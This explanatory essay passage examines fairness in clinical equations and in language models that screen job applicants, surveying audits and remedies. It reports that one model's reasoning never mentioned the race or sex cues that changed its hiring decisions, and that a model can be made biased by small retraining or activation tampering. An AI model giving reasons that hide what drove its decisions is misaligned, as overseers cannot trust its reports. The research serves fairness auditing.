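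Full PA-neutrality would bring the race-specific equations back, and that is a good reason to reject it for diagnosis. In the FiND world, the patient might have grown up with clean air and have healthy lungs. But her doctor has to treat the illness she actually has, whatever caused it, and so needs the real probability of disease, not the fictitious one. The lender's free advice for struggling borrowers raised the same problem, but here a mistake can harm someone's health.

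The cause of her low FEV1 can still help show whether she is ill. If it is low only because her trunk is short for her height, she may need no treatment, and an equation that accounts for trunk length would be more accurate. Laboratories could measure sitting height instead of asking about race. Bhakta and colleagues report that sitting height explained up to 40% of the remaining variation in lung size in one study, but that other studies found body proportions much less important. Childhood conditions affect body proportions, so correcting for sitting height could also hide some harm.

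*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) develops equations from body measurements, social factors and harmful exposures, using data on 159,893 people. Pollution belongs in a prediction of who will become ill, because it raises the risk. But Bhakta and colleagues warn against adjusting the standard of normal lung function for poverty, since this could make damaged lungs look healthy, as race-specific equations may have done.

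### Decisions that help and decisions that burden

The same score can lead to treatment for a patient or cost her money. Bhakta and colleagues describe hypothetical patients near a threshold. The patients' results appear below as percentages of the predicted value.

| Decision | Threshold | Black equation | White equation | Average equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life insurance | Higher premium below 60% | 60% | 52% | 56% |
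| Help with breathing from a ventilator | Eligible below 50% | 57% | 49% | 53% |
| Assessment for a lung transplant | Referral below 40% | 42% | 35% | 38% |
| Surgery for lung cancer | Exercise test first below 30% | 31% | 26% | 28% |

Replacing the equation for Black patients with the average one can get one patient referred for a transplant and make another pay more for life insurance. Adibi and Sadatsafavi think a single equation suits clinical care, but that race-specific scores preserve equal opportunity when employers screen applicants. The society's workshop considered using different equations for different purposes, but many participants feared that this would be too complicated and open to bias.

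The case for PA-neutrality is stronger in hiring, where a Black applicant whose lungs were damaged by pollution would otherwise lose a job as well. But firefighters need lungs that can cope with the work, and Bhakta and colleagues found no data on whether lower average lung volumes make Black workers less safe. For applicants near the threshold, it would be better to test whether each can do the job, much as surgeons use exercise tests to assess patients, than to rely on either equation.

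A disability pension is meant to help someone who can't breathe well, whatever the cause. But a worker who sues an employer over dust has to show how much the dust harmed his lungs, which requires an estimate of how well he would breathe if he hadn't been exposed. A race-specific equation might give a better estimate on average, but it could understate the loss of a Black worker who had unusually good lungs when he started. Testing workers' breathing before they start the job would avoid relying on race.

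### Cancer predictions that get worse without race

Leaving race out can also hide illness. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, developed four models to predict whether cancer would return after surgery, using data on 4,230 patients. Including race and ethnicity improved the predictions for minority patients. They warn that the worse predictions made without race and ethnicity could lead to inappropriate care.

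*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* shows how large the error from leaving out race can be in a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen women and whether to offer extra scans. With race included, the model predicted the right number of advanced cancers among Black women. Without race, it predicted only 61% as many as occurred. Removing race also reduced the share of Black women with advanced cancer whom the model placed at intermediate or high risk from 75.3% to 47.5%. For Asian women, the model without race predicted 28% too many advanced cancers.

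Including race in a lung equation lowers the lung function considered healthy for Black patients and can hide disease, whereas including it in the breast cancer model raises Black women's predicted risk to match how many of them become ill. Warping their records to the level of White women would also discard this information, even if discrimination caused the whole difference in risk.

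## Language models that screen job applicants

The old lung-function equations used race as a single input, so laboratories could drop it by changing equations. An employer that screens applicants with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, has no such input to drop. The model reads the whole CV, and an applicant's name, college, clubs, address and writing style can reveal sex or ethnicity. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. According to the paper, nearly all of the 500 largest US companies use Workday's screening software.

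### No column to delete

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can infer ethnicity and sex from a CV without a name. They generated 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. The models scored at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for sex on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. For one model, the languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, but identifying sex required more information. The score for sex was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 with activities added and 0.98 with all four kinds of information.

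There is also no agreed list of mediators. Yu, Park and Moon (*PopResume*, 2026) count education and experience as qualifications, and names and addresses as proxies, based on the defence available to US employers against claims of disparate impact. They built 60,884 CVs from population statistics, so that men and women differ in schooling and experience roughly as they do in the United States. In 53 of 120 tests, both qualifications and proxies carried some of the attribute's effect on the models' scores. In six, the direct and mediated effects cancelled out, so comparing average scores would have shown no effect.

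Yu and colleagues call their sorting one plausible choice among several. Real CVs also contain many facts that fit neither list. Membership of a robotics club, for example, may show technical skill or may only suggest that the applicant is a man.

They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests in which the CV did not state the attribute. But a model can learn an applicant's sex only from the CV, so this effect presumably runs through details that the analysis left out or grouped too coarsely. As with the invented lender, "direct" means only that the effect bypasses the listed mediators.

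### Changing only the name

Most audits avoid these questions by changing only the name on a CV. They measure how a model responds to a perceived attribute, so they also avoid doubts about whether race itself can be a cause.

Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real US job adverts and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The researchers asked 14 models whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, chose to call only the White applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured applicants with Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5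 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for differences by sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

These averages understate how often a name changed the answer. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. These figures imply that about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black applicant and about 1,460 the White applicant. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since swapping one White name for another could also change an answer.

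Other audits differ on who benefits. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details about the employer to the request.

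| Audit | What varied | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Callback | White and male names in the 2023 model; mostly Black and female names in later ones |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations, descriptions | Salary estimate | Men, by 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No reliable difference |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | Choice between two CVs, score | Chinese and Caucasian men |
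| Karvonen and Marks | Name or college | Interview | Black and female applicants, by up to 12 points |

The age of the models explains only part of this. Keita and colleagues included GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, and its pay estimates averaged $899 higher for men than for women. Perhaps a model can associate women with lower pay, as its training text does, without being less likely to recommend them for an interview. The male and female CVs also used different descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. A further test used 300 CVs with identical descriptions, so that only the name, title and pronouns differed. Three of four models gave men higher estimates when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one of four did when acting as a senior expert.

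Biases by race and sex need not be in the same direction either. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) used about 361,000 randomised CVs. Keita and colleagues summarise the result as higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men.

Measured bias also depends on how the test is designed. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, and the models appeared to select minority candidates only 39% as often as Anglo ones. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any name did, or more. Their models also usually identified a comparison of identical CVs as a test of bias, so the results may not carry over to real applicants. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex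 Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions, sometimes about the direction of bias.

Even a perfect name-swap test doesn't measure how sex or ethnicity has affected the rest of the CV. Suppose a model ignores names and gives 3 points for each year of experience. If women have two years less experience on average because more of them took time off to raise children, their average score is 6 points lower, but swapping names doesn't change any scores. The test measures a controlled direct effect, with everything else on the CV held fixed, so a model can pass it and be far from PA-neutral.

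### Telling the model to ignore race and sex

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tried four, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates close to zero. But when the prompt also included the company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

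Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap. A gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. They suspected that the company's language about diversity caused the gap, but deleting it made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the applicant's apparent race or sex had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model never mentioned either in its reasoning. Asking models for reasons does not reliably reduce unequal treatment. In Tan and colleagues' comparisons of two CVs, asking for reasons raised the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points, although some models improved.

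Newer models may be less sensitive to such details, but Vohra and Ravikiran's results cannot confirm this. Their prompts were short and left out a company description, and the older models also looked fair under those conditions.

### Redacting the text

Redaction applies fairness through unawareness to text. Some public employers already remove names, sex and nationality from applications. Chen and Xiao tested whether language models could still identify an applicant's background from what remains. They used 620 CVs for jobs in Sydney that all listed English as the only language and differed only in a final section about community work, activities and interests. The models identified the intended background in about 76% of cases. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, but with faint clues the success rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

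A model can recognise an applicant's background without scoring the applicant differently because of it. When Chen and Xiao had the models score CVs one at a time, any common effect of ethnicity was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Tan and colleagues found more consistent disadvantages for Malay and Indian applicants, but they used strongly stereotyped clues and counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. By that measure, a one-point difference can keep an applicant off the shortlist. This matters much more for an employer that interviews only the top scorers than for one that interviews everyone above a moderate threshold.

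An employer could delete the whole activities section from every CV, but it would lose some evidence of skills. Deleting the section only where it reveals a protected attribute would be worse, because those applicants would be at a disadvantage against applicants whose sections stayed. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between two otherwise identical CVs, the models preferred the one with a culturally neutral activities section to the one without the section about 65% of the time.

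Redaction also has to happen before any model reads the CV. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same but the evaluative language shifted slightly, mainly in the most extreme summaries. A recruiter who receives such a summary with the name removed may still be influenced by the name's effect on the wording.

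### Removing the model's representation of race and sex

A language model represents each piece of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in a series of layers. Karvonen and Marks look for the part of these activations that varies with race or sex and neutralise it in three steps:

1. Run the model on invented texts about people of each group and average the activations for each group.
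2. Subtract one average from the other, and scale the result. This gives a direction in which the activations shift with the attribute.
3. When the model reads a new CV, move its activations along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

In symbols, the new activations are

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v is the list of activations, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, v · u is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint. If the two groups' averages lie at 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2. A CV at 2.7 moves to 2, and so does one at 1.2. Positions at right angles to u do not change.

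This resembles averaging an attribute out of an insurance premium, because every applicant gets the same middle value. It also avoids having to collect sensitive data, since only the invented texts need labels for race and sex.

In four models with public internals, the correction reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and always below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and in settings without bias the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Employers can use the method only with access to the model's internals, which companies selling models as an online service rarely give.

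A direction derived from one task may not transfer to another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) derived a representation of race from college admissions and applied it to hiring. This cut a measure of bias from 7.28 to 2.67 in a Gemma model but did little in LLaMA 3.2. Karvonen and Marks got better transfer, perhaps because they correct every layer.

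Removing one direction can also leave traces of gender elsewhere in the representation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a more thorough method, which converts the representation of one gender into that of the other. Classifiers could still recover the original gender 63% of the time, compared with 78% before, and their accuracy at identifying a person's profession fell by 6.7 percentage points. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also found that strong removal can destroy useful information. Some loss is expected where gender and profession are correlated, because a profession such as nursing is evidence of a person's gender. Thorough removal therefore starts to erase mediators as well, without anyone having judged which ones should be removed.

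Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, doubt that equal decisions are enough to show that a model is fair. They studied 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed in racially associated names. The main model treated both groups alike, but its internal representations of them grew further apart through most of its layers. Adding that difference back in at sensitive layers reversed nearly all decisions in one direction. However, they added at least five times the average difference, so the result shows what tampering could do rather than what happens to ordinary applicants. They also made a model biased by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its parameters, so employers have good reason to repeat their audits after any retraining.

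### Rewriting an applicant's history

All three remedies leave the applicant's education and career as they are. For full PA-neutrality, the employer would need the CV she would have had if her sex or ethnicity had made no difference.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, generate such texts for invented people, in order to test methods of explaining models' decisions. They start from a causal graph with equations. Two of these, with results rounded to whole numbers within a fixed range, are

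education = 0.4 × (race + age + sex) + noise

experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise

A White woman aged 40 has codes of 2 for race, 1 for age and 0 for sex. If her noise for education is 0.2, her result is 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing only her sex to 1 gives 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's. If her noise for experience is 0.5, the same change in sex raises her result from 1.3 to 1.6, which moves her from the 6–10 year band to the 11–25 year band. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement for each version of the applicant, using the same narrative template and personal details.

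This works because Toker and colleagues know the noise. An employer would see only that the applicant has a bachelor's degree, which is consistent with any noise from −0.7 to 0.3. The applicant would have a master's as a man only if her noise was at least −0.1. Under the equations, more than half of women with only a bachelor's degree meet that condition. When the data were numbers, warping could give Amina 0.6 of a STEM degree, but a CV either lists a master's or doesn't. The employer could have the model score both versions of the CV and take a weighted average.

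Toker and colleagues asked 13 people to check samples of the texts. The checkers found 85% of the specified facts in the CVs and rated the pairs 4.1 out of 5 for plausibility as two versions of the same person. The equations could still be wrong even if the pairs are plausible, and Toker and colleagues do not claim that the equations describe the real labour market. The texts can also change in ways they were not supposed to. In one printed pair, only the applicant's social background was supposed to change, but the new version also mentions leading teams. A screening model might give the applicant a higher score for that, and the difference in scores would then not be due to social background alone.

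Asking a language model to edit the CV directly is simpler but less accurate. On the CV data, predictions based on such edits ranked the effects of two changes correctly about 52% of the time. The best alternative, which used similar CVs from other people who already had the changed characteristic, was correct 72% of the time. Similar CVs therefore seem a better guide than a model's guess about one person, provided the employer has enough of them.

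Models' guesses can also repeat stereotypes. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) had a model generate fictional people and then regenerate their lives after changing their race or sex. When the model changed Asian Americans to Black, their jobs shifted from science and technology towards the humanities. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) had a model add awards, mentoring and clubs to suit a stated race and gender. Such texts can help test a screening tool, but they are not evidence of what a real applicant would have done.

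*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) makes a much smaller change, rewriting job titles and descriptions so that they refer to the other gender. This often changes almost nothing in English, but French, Spanish and German texts need extensive rewriting because many words are gendered. A human annotator reviewed every pair. The rewritten texts extend the name-swap test to other languages but leave each person's career unchanged.

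Even an accurate rewritten CV would credit the applicant with a master's degree she does not have. If the job requires that training, the employer needs to know that she lacks it, just as the hospital needs to know whether a surgeon is trained. The case for using the rewritten CV is stronger when the employer is only deciding whom to interview, because it can still test her skills before offering her the job.
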